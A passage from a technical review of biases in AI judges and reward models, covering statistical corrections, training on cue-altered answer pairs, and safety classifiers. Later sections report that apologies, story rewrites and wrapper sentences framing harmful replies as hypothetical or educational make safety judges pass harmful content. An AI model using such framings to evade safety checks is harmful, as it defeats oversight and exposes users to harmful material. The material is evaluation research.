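| PPI++ | ±5.5 points |

With this judge, the analyst would do better to ignore the AI verdicts than to correct them for misclassification. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a variance condition that a judge must meet to improve on human labels alone. Under this condition, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both, even at a true win rate of 50%, where the judge helps most. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval.

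The misclassification correction is more accurate than subtracting the judge's average error when the calibration set comes from different models than the test. Suppose the labelled comparisons involve a weaker model that wins 25% of the time, but the judge reports 45%. If the judge then reports 60% for a new model whose true rate is 50%, subtracting the 20-point error gives 40%. The misclassification correction still gives 50%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how often the model wins. Lee, Zeng and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations. The advantage holds only if the judge has the same error rates on both models.

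### When the errors depend on a cue

A judge with a length bias doesn't have the same error rates for every model. Suppose its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85 when the model's answer is short, but 0.95 and 0.55 when it is long. The judge then recognises nearly all the wins of long answers but also counts many of their losses as wins. If half the answers in the calibration set are long, and wins are equally common among long and short answers, the average rates are 0.9 and 0.7, as before. The table shows two models that each truly win 50% of the time.

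| Model | Judge reports | Corrected with average rates | Corrected with rates for its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes long answers | 70% | 67% | 50% |
| Always writes short answers | 50% | 33% | 50% |

Using the average rates leaves the verbose model overrated and widens a false lead from 20 points to 33, because dividing by 0.6 magnifies the difference between the two models.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest that future work estimate separate error rates for short and long answers, correct each group and then combine the results. Every group needs its own human labels, and groups where the judge is weak need the most. The analyst also has to know which cue biases the judge. Prediction-powered inference works without that knowledge if the labelled sample comes from the model under test, which means collecting new labels for each new model. The measured difference between judge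 and human scores then includes any leniency towards that model's style.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure on real data, where the judges' errors differ between two models rather than two lengths. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and two judges marked the answers right or wrong. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 and 0.18, against 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's.

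| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Misclassification correction, one pair of rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Misclassification correction, separate rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With shared rates, the correction put the wrong model further ahead, and the 95% intervals excluded zero. Separate rates removed the false certainty, but the intervals were too wide to be useful (from −63.5 to +52.8 for Mistral Large). Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, and it overstated the lead.

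Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between them before relying on a shared correction. But a small difference isn't enough to justify using one. In mathematics, the two models were only 0.3 points apart, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, while PPI++ put it ahead by less than one point with both.

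### Filtering out what several judges share

Using several judges can also reduce errors, but a majority vote removes only the errors they make independently. If most of the judges prefer long answers, the vote will still favor long answers. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to separate such shared biases from quality without labels or named cues. They treat each judge's score as the result of hidden factors. One is quality, and the others are confounders, which are influences such as length that affect several judges at once.

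The method starts from the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which records how they vary together across many answers. It splits the inverse of that matrix, $\Theta$, into two parts:

$$\Theta=S-L$$

$S$ has few non-zero entries outside its diagonal and captures direct links between particular judges, while $L$ captures the few hidden factors that many judges share. The method treats the strongest factor in $L$ as quality and weights the judges by how closely they follow it. For yes/no and pairwise verdicts, a second version sorts the judges into three nearly independent groups. It estimates the typical scores for each combination of quality and confounder from how the groups' scores vary together.

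Choosing the strongest factor works only if the judges agree more about quality than about anything else. If length influences them more than quality does, the method will treat length as quality and strengthen the bias. The factor could also mix quality with style, as in the GPT-4o ratings that Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues analysed. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a small set of human ratings when in doubt.

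The tests covered 12 public benchmarks with 11 to 20 small judges. The method had the lowest error on all six scoring tasks. Its largest improvement was on the UltraFeedback dataset, where its error was 26.8% lower than that of majority vote and 9% lower than that of a plain average of the judges' scores. On five of the six classification and preference tasks, one of the two versions was the most accurate method. But the versions can differ widely, so an operator without labels may choose the wrong one. On one preference dataset, the second version reached 69.5% accuracy and the first 54.3%, below the 62.6% of a majority vote.

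A test with altered answers measures bias more directly. The judges scored answers from 1 to 10 before and after emoji and formatting, or a fake citation, were added. With a plain average, formatting shifted the combined score by 0.51 points and the citation shifted it by 0.33. With the new method, the shifts were 0.38 and 0.23, or 26% and 28% smaller. These figures ignore the direction of the shift. A combined score that varies less overall would also shift less, even if it separated good answers from bad ones less well.

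The hidden confounders can also help an operator discover which cues matter. On a set of peer reviews, one confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. On a set of answers rated for safety, the strongest correlation was also with length, but it was only 0.12, so most of what that confounder represented remained unidentified.

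## Training judges on pairs that differ only in a cue

Calibration corrects a judge's scores without changing the judge, so the operator has to repeat it for every new batch of answers. Developers with access to the judge's weights can instead retrain it on pairs designed to weaken its response to a cue. They pay for the pairs and the training once, and later verdicts cost no more than before.

### Building a pair

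The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a cue, such as technical jargon, and find answers that lack it.
2. Have a language model rewrite an answer to add the cue and change nothing else.
3. Have the model rewrite the result to remove the cue, and use this second rewrite as the plain version.
4. Label the pair, and discard it if the rewriting changed which answer is better.

The third step corrects for the side effects of rewriting. Suppose the judge gives the original answer a score of $r$, the cue adds $c$, and the fluent wording a model introduces whenever it rewrites text adds $w$. The first rewrite then scores $r+c+w$ and the second $r+w$, so their difference is $c$. Comparing the first rewrite with the original would give $c+w$. The correction works only if both rewrites add the same $w$ and the second restores the original content.

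Pairs meant to differ only in a cue often differ in content too. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length cue with a short sentence on the benefits of exercise and a longer version that adds jogging and cycling, a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol. A judge that prefers the longer version may be responding to the extra information. The paper's vagueness cue is even harder to isolate, because an answer that lists many topics without explaining any of them differs from a specific answer in substance.

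### What the label teaches

Developers can label the version with the cue as the loser, label the two versions as a tie, or pair a worse answer that has the cue with a better one that doesn't, and each approach teaches the judge something different.

Suppose a reward model learns from 1,000 pairs in which one answer is structured and people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time, as in the Skywork training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined. If structure is unrelated to quality, the Bradley–Terry model gives structure a bonus of $\ln(655/345)$. The table shows how adding another 1,000 pairs, each with two answers equal in substance, would change that bonus.

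| Label on the added pairs | Resulting bonus for structure |
|---|---|
| No pairs added | 0.64 |
| The structured version loses | −0.72 |
| The two versions tie | 0.31 |

If the structured version always loses, 310 added pairs would cancel the bonus, and 1,000 turn it into a larger penalty. The right number depends on how strong the bias was to begin with. Ties can't cause this reversal. For a difference in score of $\Delta$, the usual training loss for a tie is

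$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is smallest at $\Delta=0$. Adding more ties brings the bonus closer to zero but never below it. This makes ties the natural choice if the target is indifference. If people really do find lists helpful, even ties can push the judge past the human rate.

With the third label, the pair differs in quality as well as in the cue. If the better answer leads by $q$ on content and the cue adds $b$ to the worse answer's score, training widens the margin $q-b$. The judge can widen it by giving more weight to content, giving less to the cue, or penalising the cue. If the cue always appears on the worse answer, the judge can learn to penalise it without assessing the content. Adding pairs in which the better answer has the cue would remove this shortcut.

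### Attractive wrong answers

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, produced an early dataset with the third label. They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers with a particular cue, but the answers often weren't convincing enough. Asking for a particular kind of error worked better, so they did that and relied on GPT-4's usual polished writing for the cues.

Two methods produced the pairs. In one, a strong model answered a slightly different question, and its polished but off-topic answer was labeled worse than a weaker model's relevant one. In the other, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate fault, such as a factual error or an omission. Removing the pairs that two existing judges both got right left 8,504, which were added to 268,000 human preferences.

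They tested the result on 80 handmade pairs covering six ways a wrong answer can appeal to a judge. The table compares models with and without the added data. The judge is based on Llama 3 8B, and the reward model is an existing one that the team partly retrained.

| Appeal of the wrong answer | Judge, without → with | Reward model, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 76.5% → 85.3% | 41.2% → 82.4% |
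| Specific details | 92.9% → 100% | 100% → 92.9% |
| Invents a text the user forgot to supply | 34.6% → 92.3% | 53.8% → 46.2% |
| Continues the user's text | 83.3% → 95.8% | 91.7% → 100% |
| Answers a question inside the user's text | 29.2% → 50.0% | 58.3% → 83.3% |
| Repeats familiar knowledge | 75.0% → 83.3% | 91.7% → 58.3% |
| All | 66.3% → 85.0% | 71.3% → 77.5% |

The judge improved in every category, but the reward model got worse in three. Each category has only 12 to 17 pairs, and two of the declines are one pair each. The third, on familiar knowledge, is four pairs out of 12. Only length and specific details are clearly surface cues, and the other categories partly test whether the judge understood the request.

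Park and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of counterexamples "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction" and advise using it only alongside other preference data. GPT-4 wrote most of the losing answers, so a judge could also learn to penalize GPT-4's style.

Some of the measured gain comes from similarity between the training and test data. Park and colleagues made their off-topic training pairs by adapting the method used to produce the off-topic answers in one part of LLMBar. Without these pairs, accuracy on LLMBar fell from 81.4% to 67.2%, but accuracy on two other benchmarks hardly changed.

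### Five cues, one at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted bias toward named cues. They started with four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork. On the test pairs, cue strength had a mean correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The models therefore rewarded cues that people, on balance, slightly disliked.

Crowd workers supplied the human choices for length, structure, jargon and flattery. Judging the vagueness pairs required knowledge of language processing research, so three of the researchers did that themselves.

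The team built the training data from Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the cue. GPT-4o added the cue to the losing answer and the winner stayed as it was, so these pairs have the third label and don't include the second rewrite used for the test pairs. There were 500 pairs for flattery and 750 or 1,000 for each of the other cues. For structure and jargon, the team added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena in which the cue appeared about as often as in the original training data.

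The table shows by how many percentage points training changed skew (how often the version with the cue wins) and miscalibration (how often the model disagrees with the human majority).

| Cue | Change in skew (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
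| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Training cut the average gap between the models' skew and people's by about half, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. It reduced average miscalibration by about a sixth, from 39.4% to 32.5%.

The two measures differ because a reward model can choose the cue less often without getting better at telling when it helps. If its choices on individual pairs were unrelated to people's, its miscalibration would be

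$$s(1-h)+h(1-s)$$

where $s$ is its skew and $h$ the human one. Each point of skew removed would then lower miscalibration by $1-2h$ points. People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time and the version with jargon 20.9% of the time, so the falls in skew would lower miscalibration by about 5 points for length and 15 for jargon. The actual falls were 3.4 and 17.0 points. For these two cues, the lower miscalibration therefore probably reflects a general shift away from the cue rather than better judgment of individual answers.

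Miscalibration rose for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, for the same reason. The reward models had preferred structured answers about as often as people did, roughly 90% of the time, so any reduction moved them away from the human rate. Miscalibration also rose for flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%, where the models' skew had started below the human one. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection. The increases could be due to chance, but the training pairs push a model away from the cue wherever it starts. Developers should therefore measure the bias first and train only against cues that the model overvalues.

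Training on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each, gave similar results. Skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, from 47.5% to about 23% for jargon and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness. This joint training lowered accuracy on RewardBench by about 0.9 points on average, while training on one cue at a time barely changed it. The team retrained only reward models, so the results don't show whether the method would help the proprietary judges in their study, which preferred flattery much more strongly.

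### Twelve cues, for judges and reward models

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to twelve cues and to judges that reason before giving a verdict. The cues include length, citations, formatting, confident wording, flattery, claims about majority opinion, answer order and statements of the author's gender or race.

For most cues, GPT-4o wrote a new losing answer that sounded plausible, contained a subtle error and displayed the cue. For the majority-opinion and order cues, only the prompt changed. GPT-4o then checked whether the original winner was still better and rejected 11.9% of the pairs.

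The judge first learned from 100 examples of GPT-4o's reasoning per cue. Reinforcement learning then gave it a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and deducted 0.5 for a badly formatted reply. There was one pair with an added cue for every four ordinary pairs.

For reward models, Zhou and colleagues used a loss that compares the winner with several losers at once. Let $s^+$ be the winner's score, $s^-$ the original loser's and $\tilde s_i$ the scores of the losers with added cues. The loss is

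$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+e^{s^-/\tau}+\sum_i e^{\tilde s_i/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the closest rivals. Lowering it requires the winner to outscore all the others.

The test started from human-labelled pairs of answers. For most cues, Gemini 2.0 Flash removed the cue from the better answer and added it to the worse one. The flip rate is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after this change. It overstates bias because some verdicts would change after any rewriting. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 correct verdicts became wrong, a flip rate of 10.2%. But 291 wrong verdicts became correct, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points.

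The table compares ordinary training with training that added either the OffsetBias data or the new pairs.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, cue on worse answer | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, judge | Ordinary | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| | With OffsetBias | 74.8% | 66.9% | 20.5% |
| | With the new pairs | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reward model | Ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% |
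| | With OffsetBias | 77.4% | 60.9% | 29.6% |
| | With the new pairs | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | Ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% |
| | With OffsetBias | 78.4% | 63.5% | 27.7% |
| | With the new pairs | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% |

Training on the new pairs cut flip rates by about 50% to 70%, and the pairs contributed more to the reduction than the new loss did. With a standard pairwise loss, these pairs lowered the Qwen reward model's flip rate from 33.3% to 14.4%. The new loss without the new pairs lowered it only to 30.4%.

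All three models trained on the new pairs were more accurate when the worse answer had the cue than on the original pairs. Ignoring the cue would only have restored the original accuracy. Training removed 165% of the bias in the judge and 125% and 133% in the two reward models, measured by the accuracy lost to the cue. The models probably learned to penalise the cue, since it marked the losing answer in most of the training pairs. But Gemini's rewriting may also have made the worse answers easier to recognise, for example by making an error more obvious. Tests with the cue on the better answer could separate the two explanations, but Zhou and colleagues don't report any.

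Two doctoral students checked 100 of the rewritten or newly written training pairs. They found the cue in 87% and judged the original winner still better in 96%. Specific details were the hardest cue to add, with a success rate of 71%. A second model, Qwen3 235B, agreed with GPT-4o's check on 83.7% of pairs, which Zhou and colleagues take as evidence that GPT-4o did not favour its own work. The students' check is better evidence, because if the comparison with Qwen3 covered all generated pairs, a checker that approved every one would have agreed with GPT-4o 88.1% of the time.

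Training lowered agreement with the correct labels on JudgeBench by 3.7 points for the judge and by 2.6 and 4.0 points for the reward models, but changed RewardBench scores by less than a point. Using a larger share of the new pairs did not help further. With as many new pairs as ordinary ones, the judge's flip rate was 11.9%, slightly higher than when one pair in five was new, and its agreement on another benchmark, RMB, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

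### When nobody has named the cue

A developer can rewrite answers only for cues that someone has already identified. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) avoids this limitation by reusing answers to other questions. It adds four answers from two unrelated questions to the two answers to the original question. Either original answer counts as better than any unrelated one, and two unrelated answers count as tied. The six answers form 15 pairs, so each original pair yields 14 new ones.

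In the new pairs, each answer wins when matched with its own question and loses when matched with a different one, so features that don't depend on the question, such as length or bold type, don't predict the winner. In the original data, the longer answer won about 60% of the time. In the combined data, the lengths were roughly balanced.

With this training, a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B improved from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench. Its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on the hard chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Some of the gain on hard chat questions may come from a preference for short answers, since always picking the shorter answer does very well there. Tied pairs contributed little, since models trained with the reward model's feedback performed about equally well whether or not the reward model's training included them.

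A reward model trained this way could also continue to prefer the longer of two relevant answers. Unrelated answers are easy to recognise, so the model could learn to ignore length only when neither answer is relevant.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Crome, a method that also trains the reward model on differences in real quality. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy or clarity. It then improves a weak answer on one attribute or worsens a strong answer on one, and the reward model is trained to prefer the better version. According to *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), RRM weakens the influence of irrelevant features, while Crome strengthens the influence of relevant ones.

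Changing a real attribute of an answer usually changes its surface features too. A clearer version may also be shorter, so the model could learn to reward shortness instead of clarity. Crome reuses the same two versions with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Clarity no longer matters because neither version answers that question, but the versions still differ in length, so the model learns not to reward length. The training loss is the usual loss for pairs with a winner plus a tie loss for these pairs.

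With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, a version of Crome that directly compares two answers scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training. Most of the lead over RRM came from safety (12.4 points) and reasoning (7.1 points). On the hard chat questions, Crome did worse than RRM in three of six combinations of base model and training format. The overall gain is therefore mainly evidence that Crome recognises quality better, and only weak evidence that it resists surface cues.

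### Results on cues outside the training

A judge might learn to ignore only the cues in its training pairs. The trained bias detector, for instance, often did harm on cues outside its training. Zhou and colleagues used the same list of cues for training and testing, so their main results don't show how well the correction transfers to new cues. They could test this by training on eleven cues and testing on the twelfth, then repeating this for each cue.

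Their comparison with OffsetBias partly answers this, because Park and colleagues did not build that dataset around Zhou and colleagues' list. With the same pairwise loss, training on OffsetBias lowered the Qwen reward model's flip rate by 3.7 points, while training on the targeted pairs lowered it by 18.9. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues started with were trained on Skywork data, which includes OffsetBias, yet they still chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. Both results suggest that general training against attractive errors transfers only weakly to particular cues.

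Liu, Xiong and colleagues tested a cue that their method doesn't specifically target. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the winning answers in the training data, then had reward models choose the best of 8 or 64 new answers, some of which began with the same phrase. The RRM chose answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did. This shows that the method can counteract a cue it doesn't target if the cue is in the training data, but the test didn't cover cues that first appear after training.

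The closest test of unfamiliar cues is reWordBench, which changes RewardBench pairs in 23 ways that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing them or adding punctuation, irrelevant text or code. Crome's training pairs included none of these changes, and its Gemma 2 9B model beat the comparison models on 21 of the 23. Srivastava and colleagues reconstructed the benchmark because it was not public. They also repeated the experiment using an open model, Gemma 3 27B, to write the training pairs, and report the average accuracies below.

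| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 |

Crome was the most accurate on the altered pairs, but it was also more accurate before the alterations. Its accuracy fell about a sixth less than it did with ordinary training, and RRM achieved most of that reduction too.

A variant of Crome did better on this test. It rewrites the losing answer to match the winner's content while keeping the loser's style, then labels the two a tie. Like a cue-perturbed pair, the two answers differ mainly in style, but nobody has to name the cue. In a comparison of several kinds of tied pair, this variant had the highest accuracy on reWordBench, 12.5% above RRM, while the unrelated-question ties did best on RewardBench. Srivastava and colleagues still prefer the unrelated questions,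 partly because a rewrite never matches the winner's content exactly and partly because adding that content can change the losing answer's style.

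## Corrections for judgments of harm and ethics

Many of the tests so far used questions with a correct answer, or cues that an operator could separate from the substance. Judgments of harm seldom have a reference answer, because many different replies to a harmful request can be safe. The cues can rarely be separated from the substance either, because they are common parts of a safe reply. Language models usually apologise when they refuse, good medical advice includes warnings, and a good answer about a conspiracy theory cites sources.

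A judge can therefore do well by looking for the cue alone. Suppose half the replies in a test are safe, and an apology appears in 80% of the safe replies and 10% of the unsafe ones. A judge that calls every apologetic reply safe and every other reply unsafe is right 85% of the time, but it would pass any harmful text that began with "I'm sorry".

In ethics, people also disagree about what a correction should aim for. *OMIT the Action* (2026) measures omission bias, a preference for inaction, in the moral judgments of eight models. A model with this bias might advise a patient to keep a scheduled operation but advise against scheduling the same operation. Some moral theories hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so removing every difference in how a model judges acting and not acting would mean rejecting those theories.

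### How much an apology sways a judge

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) measured the effect of five cues on 11 judge models, all from 2024 or earlier. Specialist annotators wrote 576 prompts on child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Various models answered them, producing 2,303 pairs of answers with human labels. For three of the cues, the researchers added a fixed text to an answer: an apology with a statement that the chatbot cannot respond, a fake source, or a closing offer of further help. For the fourth, a model reworded the answer at greater length. The fifth was the order of the answers.

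In one test, the judge compared an answer with its altered copy and could declare a tie, which was the correct verdict. In the other, the researchers added the cue to all of one model's answers and measured how much that model's win rate against another model changed. For every cue except order, they averaged the results over both orders.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Bias score for an apology | Change in win rate from an apology (points) | Change in win rate from order (points) |
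|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | 0.66 | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 70% | 0.46 | 4 | −16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 0.76 | 12 | −23 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 0.83 | 13 | −15 |
| Mistral Large | 68% | 0.39 | 1 | −12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 0.97 | 15 | −4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | 0.48 | 12 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | 0.67 | 10 | −29 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 0.40 | 5 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −0.02 | 1 | 13 |
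| Command R | 62% | −0.49 | −8 | 0 |

In the last column, a positive figure means that the judge favoured the first answer.

GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the apologetic copy of the same answer (the paper's text gives the maximum as 98%, its table as 97%). The effect shrinks when the answers come from two different models, because other differences then matter too, but a 15-point shift could still reverse the ranking of two similar models. How often a model agrees with people is a poor predictor of this bias. Llama 3 70B agreed with people most often and still had a score of 0.66, while Command R Plus, whose choices apologies barely affected, tied for the lowest agreement.

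The other cues mattered less. Longer wording moved win rates by at most 2 points, perhaps because the rewriting added no information. No judge clearly favoured the fake sources, and several penalised them. That may be reasonable, because a false claim that cites Wikipedia contains a second falsehood, so a tie isn't obviously the right target for this cue.

### Juries of several judges

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried to reduce these biases with juries, in which several judges vote and the majority decides. One jury had the larger models from each family, and another had the smaller ones. They chose the members of a third, "strong" jury partly for their biases. Command R Plus resisted most cues, while Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B agreed well with people and had opposite preferences for order.

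The strong jury had the least bias of the three in both tests and agreed with people on 70% of pairs, close to the best single judge. But it still favoured apologies and was affected by order. The paper shows the remaining bias only in charts, so there is no exact figure for the share removed.

The members' own scores give a rough estimate of the jury's bias toward apologies, assuming that Command R Plus always calls a tie and that Claude and Llama each either call a tie or pick the apologetic copy. The jury then picks that copy only when both Claude and Llama do. This happens in $0.46\times0.66$, or about 30%, of pairs if they choose independently, and in 46% if Llama picks it whenever Claude does. Even 30% is a large residual bias, and Command R Plus would do better on apologies by itself. The jury's advantage is that it agrees with people more often than Command R Plus does.

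A more basic problem with the jury of larger models is that all its members except Command R Plus favour apologies. Bias from answer order is easier to deal with, since an operator can swap the answers.

### Harmful replies in another style

Changing a reply's style can also affect judges that specialise in harm. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four such models, which label a single reply as harmful or safe. They took 100 replies, half of them harmful according to human annotators, and had a language model rewrite each as a list, a news report and a story. New human labels for the rewritten replies matched the old ones at least 99% of the time. The table gives the false negative rate, the share of harmful replies that the judge called safe.

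| Judge | Original | List | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

There were 50 harmful replies, so each counts for 2 points and the largest increase amounts to 12 replies. Llama Guard didn't miss more harmful replies when they were written as stories, but it called 18% of the safe stories harmful, up from 12%. Lists slightly improved accuracy for all four judges. A developer comparing a model that tends to write stories with one that writes lists could therefore measure a difference in safety that comes from the judge rather than the models.

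### One request, four replies

A correction should make the judge ignore an apology but still distinguish compliance from refusal. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant illustrate their cues with a request for ten posts claiming that "chemtrails" are real. Four possible replies are the posts alone, the same posts after an apology, a plain refusal, and the same refusal with an apology.

If the judge labels replies one at a time, it should label both sets of posts unsafe and both refusals safe. If it compares replies, it should prefer either refusal to either set of posts, and call a tie when only the apology differs, since an apology may make a refusal more polite but doesn't make it safer.

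Suppose a refusal leads the posts by 2 in log-odds on substance alone. The table shows the first reply's lead when the judge ignores the apology, adds 3 for it, or deducts 3 for it.

| First reply against second reply | Ignores the apology | Adds 3 | Deducts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with apology against plain posts | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Refusal with apology against plain refusal | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Plain refusal against posts with apology | 2 | −1 | 5 |
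| Refusal with apology against plain posts | 2 | 5 | −1 |

A judge that rewards apologies wrongly prefers the apologetic posts to the plain refusal. If the correction goes too far, the judge gets that comparison right but wrongly prefers the plain posts to the apologetic refusal. To detect both errors, a test set needs apologetic and plain versions of both the posts and the refusal.

### When tone is part of the harm

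Telling the judge to ignore tone altogether would be simpler, and it works for the posts, but it fails when the tone itself is harmful. Suppose someone who has stopped eating asks why they feel dizzy. Two replies give the same medical explanation, but one urges the person to get help and the other praises their self-control. A judge that ignores tone rates the replies equally, although the second encourages self-harm. It would also rate a polite refusal the same as one that tells the user they are worthless.

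Safety policies often treat such differences as substantive. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's annotators used a definition of toxicity that includes abusive or trivialising language, and one of self-harm content that includes glorification and endorsement.

Warnings can also change how harmful a reply is. In an example from *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for a warm, humorous account of inhaling gas from whipped-cream canisters. Two models described the sensation. The judge called one reply safe because it put nerve damage first, and the other unsafe because it described pleasure with too little warning. A judge told to ignore disclaimers could miss this difference.

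A narrower option is to instruct the judge that an apology does not make a harmful reply harmless. The judge prompt in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) labels a reply that gives useful harmful instructions as harmful "even if it includes warnings or apologies". The rubric in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) likewise states that disclaimers do not override harmful content. The researchers checked that rubric against 624 examples they had labelled themselves. Both suit requests for dangerous instructions, but they define harm as practical assistance, so they could miss a reply that praises self-harm without explaining how to do it.

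Operators can instead score manner as a separate criterion. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) rates conversations about mental health separately on therapeutic alliance, crisis assessment and the safety of the advice. A warm reply that misses a crisis can then score well on therapeutic alliance and badly on crisis assessment. The safety criteria still need to cover contempt and encouragement, since a low score for manner alone may not be enough for a reply to be rated unsafe.

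### Warnings and rubrics tested on harm

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence on warnings in *Style Over Substance: Content-Invariant Wrappers Flip LLM Safety-Judge Verdicts*. They added fixed sentences before or after 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, leaving the original text unchanged, and counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

One addition to the harmful replies, which opened with a refusal and introduced the harmful text as hypothetical, led GPT-4o mini to call safe 19.9% of the replies it had correctly flagged as harmful. The original prompt already included a warning that a reply is unsafe if it starts with a refusal and then supplies the harmful detail. A shorter prompt, with instructions to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and grade only actionable harmful content, reduced the figure to 1.7%. If the target is that no verdicts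 change, the shorter prompt removed about 91% of the effect.

The shorter prompt caused few errors on refusals. When a lecture about danger followed the refusal, GPT-4o mini flagged 2.3% of refusals under the shorter prompt and 0.4% under the longer one. But these rates cover only replies that the judge had labelled correctly before the lecture was added, so they don't measure whether the shorter prompt misses replies that are harmful because of their contempt or encouragement. An instruction to ignore tone should do worst on those replies. The two prompts also differ in more than their warnings, so it is unclear which change helped.

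Other judges hardly needed the correction. With the longer prompt, the same addition changed 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. Llama Guard 4 passed 12.3% of harmful replies when a sentence said they were for a university course. No addition changed more than 1.2% of the verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, another model built to detect harm.

Much of the effect seems to come from claims in the added sentence. Additions that only changed the tone reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts on average, while those that made a new claim reversed 6.2%. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's apology also included a claim that the chatbot could not respond, so the apparent refusal may have affected their judges more than the regret did.

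Comparing two prompts can mislead, because small changes in wording strongly affect safety judges' verdicts. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same replies with 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. It called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful, depending on the prompt. Across the six models tested, the average rate was 10.7% with prompts that had the judge check each claim separately and 13.6% with prompts that asked for one overall judgment. Rewording a prompt of the same type could change a model's rate by up to 20 percentage points. Zhang had no human labels and so cannot say which prompts were more accurate. Anyone testing a rubric or a warning should try several wordings of each.

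Rubrics written for individual requests have improved accuracy. Li, Huang and colleagues had a language model, Hy3, list the possible harms for each request, with exemptions such as refusals and neutral discussion. A separate set of questions covered usefulness. On 236 replies with human labels, three judges agreed with the labels more often when they used these rubrics than when they used a general safety prompt.

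| Judge | General safety prompt | Rubric for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.5% | 89.4% |

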